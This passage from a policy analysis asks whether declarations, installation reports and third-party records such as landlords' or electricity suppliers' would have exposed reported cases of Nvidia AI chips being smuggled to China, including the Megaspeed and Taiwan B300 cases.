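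Maruccia describes Janford Realtor, an American front company that allegedly helped send hundreds of Nvidia chips to China. A declaration would have shown officials that a company with an estate agent's name was buying AI hardware. They might have questioned the purchase on the day of the first sale, even though the seller's and buyer's records agreed.

The Supermicro case depends on a similar judgement. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space it needed, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of operating AI data centres. Nvidia replies that a start-up's plans for growth are not a warning sign.

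New companies often buy equipment before their buildings are ready, so a lack of power on the day of the order proves little. An installation deadline would have tested Nvidia's explanation. If OBON had reported thousands of servers running, officials could have asked its electricity supplier whether it was using that much power. Without that check, OBON could have filed false installation reports and shown visitors the replicas.

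The system could have helped show whether Megaspeed's chips were moved to China or only rented to Chinese customers, a question investigators have spent years trying to resolve. GZERO Media reported an allegation that some of the company's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. If they did, an honest installation report should have lacked their serial numbers, and an officer checking a false report should have found the servers missing from the racks. If Chinese customers only rented the chips, the records would have matched the servers in the racks. The United States added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist in late November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, more than two years after the investigation began.

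The Taiwan case is the hardest test of declarations. Prosecutors say that false documents showed 130 Nvidia B300 servers at a rented facility in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The Associated Press reports that 74 of them reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56, which were bound for a company in Japan, after noticing irregularities.

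A system limited to exports would have had no record of the first sale, because the seller's local distributor and the supposed user were both in Taiwan. If domestic sales had also been recorded, officers at the port could have compared serial numbers and found that all 130 servers were supposed to be in the rented facility, but only if someone had opened the crates. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reports that when Taiwanese authorities detained three suspects in May 2026, prosecutors alleged that their export declaration had misstated both the goods and the destination.

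In principle, seven of the ten cases could have produced a mismatch before the known investigation or seizure, or at least before the goods left. The real number would have been lower, because the test assumes that officials read every record on time, which the DEA did not do with its opioid data. It also assumes that the smugglers would have behaved the same way under different rules, although several had already forged leases or faked serial-number labels.

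### Why would a smuggler file?

The strongest objection to requiring declarations is that criminals do not file truthful ones. The Gatekeeper network filed false export declarations for two months, and nobody questioned them until agents already knew about the warehouse. On this view, a new form would burden honest companies, and smugglers would falsify it too.

Supporters can accept that smugglers will lie, because their case rests on the second record, which comes from somebody else. Suppose a manufacturer reports selling 200 servers to a company in Johor, and the company secretly sends them to Shenzhen. If the company files nothing, its installation report is overdue. If it claims to have installed the servers, it has given officials an address and 200 serial numbers to check. If it claims to have resold them, the supposed buyer must confirm the sale. In each case, an investigator has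 specific machines, a date and the name of somebody to question.

CNAS adds that small distributors abroad have a reason to file, because not filing would break US rules and BIS could advise Nvidia and others to stop supplying them. That threat would do little to deter a shell company.

A missing report is useful evidence of diversion only if honest buyers usually file on time. Suppose 10,000 buyers each receive a delivery, and the 200 who divert their chips all fail to report installing them. If 10 per cent of the 9,800 honest buyers also miss the deadline, that adds 980 missing reports, and only 17 per cent of the total come from diverters. If an automatic reminder cuts the honest late filers to 1 per cent, they account for only 98 missing reports, and the diverters' share rises to 67 per cent. These rates are invented too, but they suggest that a cheap reminder could improve detection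 more than a longer form would.

The second record is worth much less if the people who keep it are part of the scheme. Suppose a smuggler has a one in five chance of corrupting each of three record keepers. If those chances are independent, the smuggler will corrupt all three less than 1 per cent of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

But people at companies that do business with each other can join the same diversion scheme. The defendants in Taiwan include a distribution manager at Nvidia, two sales managers at Supermicro and the chief executive of one of Supermicro's distributors, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). If the allegations are true, the chip designer, the server maker and the distributor could each have filed a declaration supporting the same false account.

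The objection therefore holds when only the companies in the sale report to the government. It is much weaker if one of the records comes from someone who does not profit from the sale, such as a customs officer, the data centre's landlord or its electricity supplier. In Taiwan, the landlord of the rented facility could have told an official whether 130 servers had ever arrived.

Smugglers could abandon the routes that declarations cover, much as drug traffickers turned to unlisted chemicals. A Chinese company that can no longer get servers through a reseller in Malaysia might rent computing power there instead.
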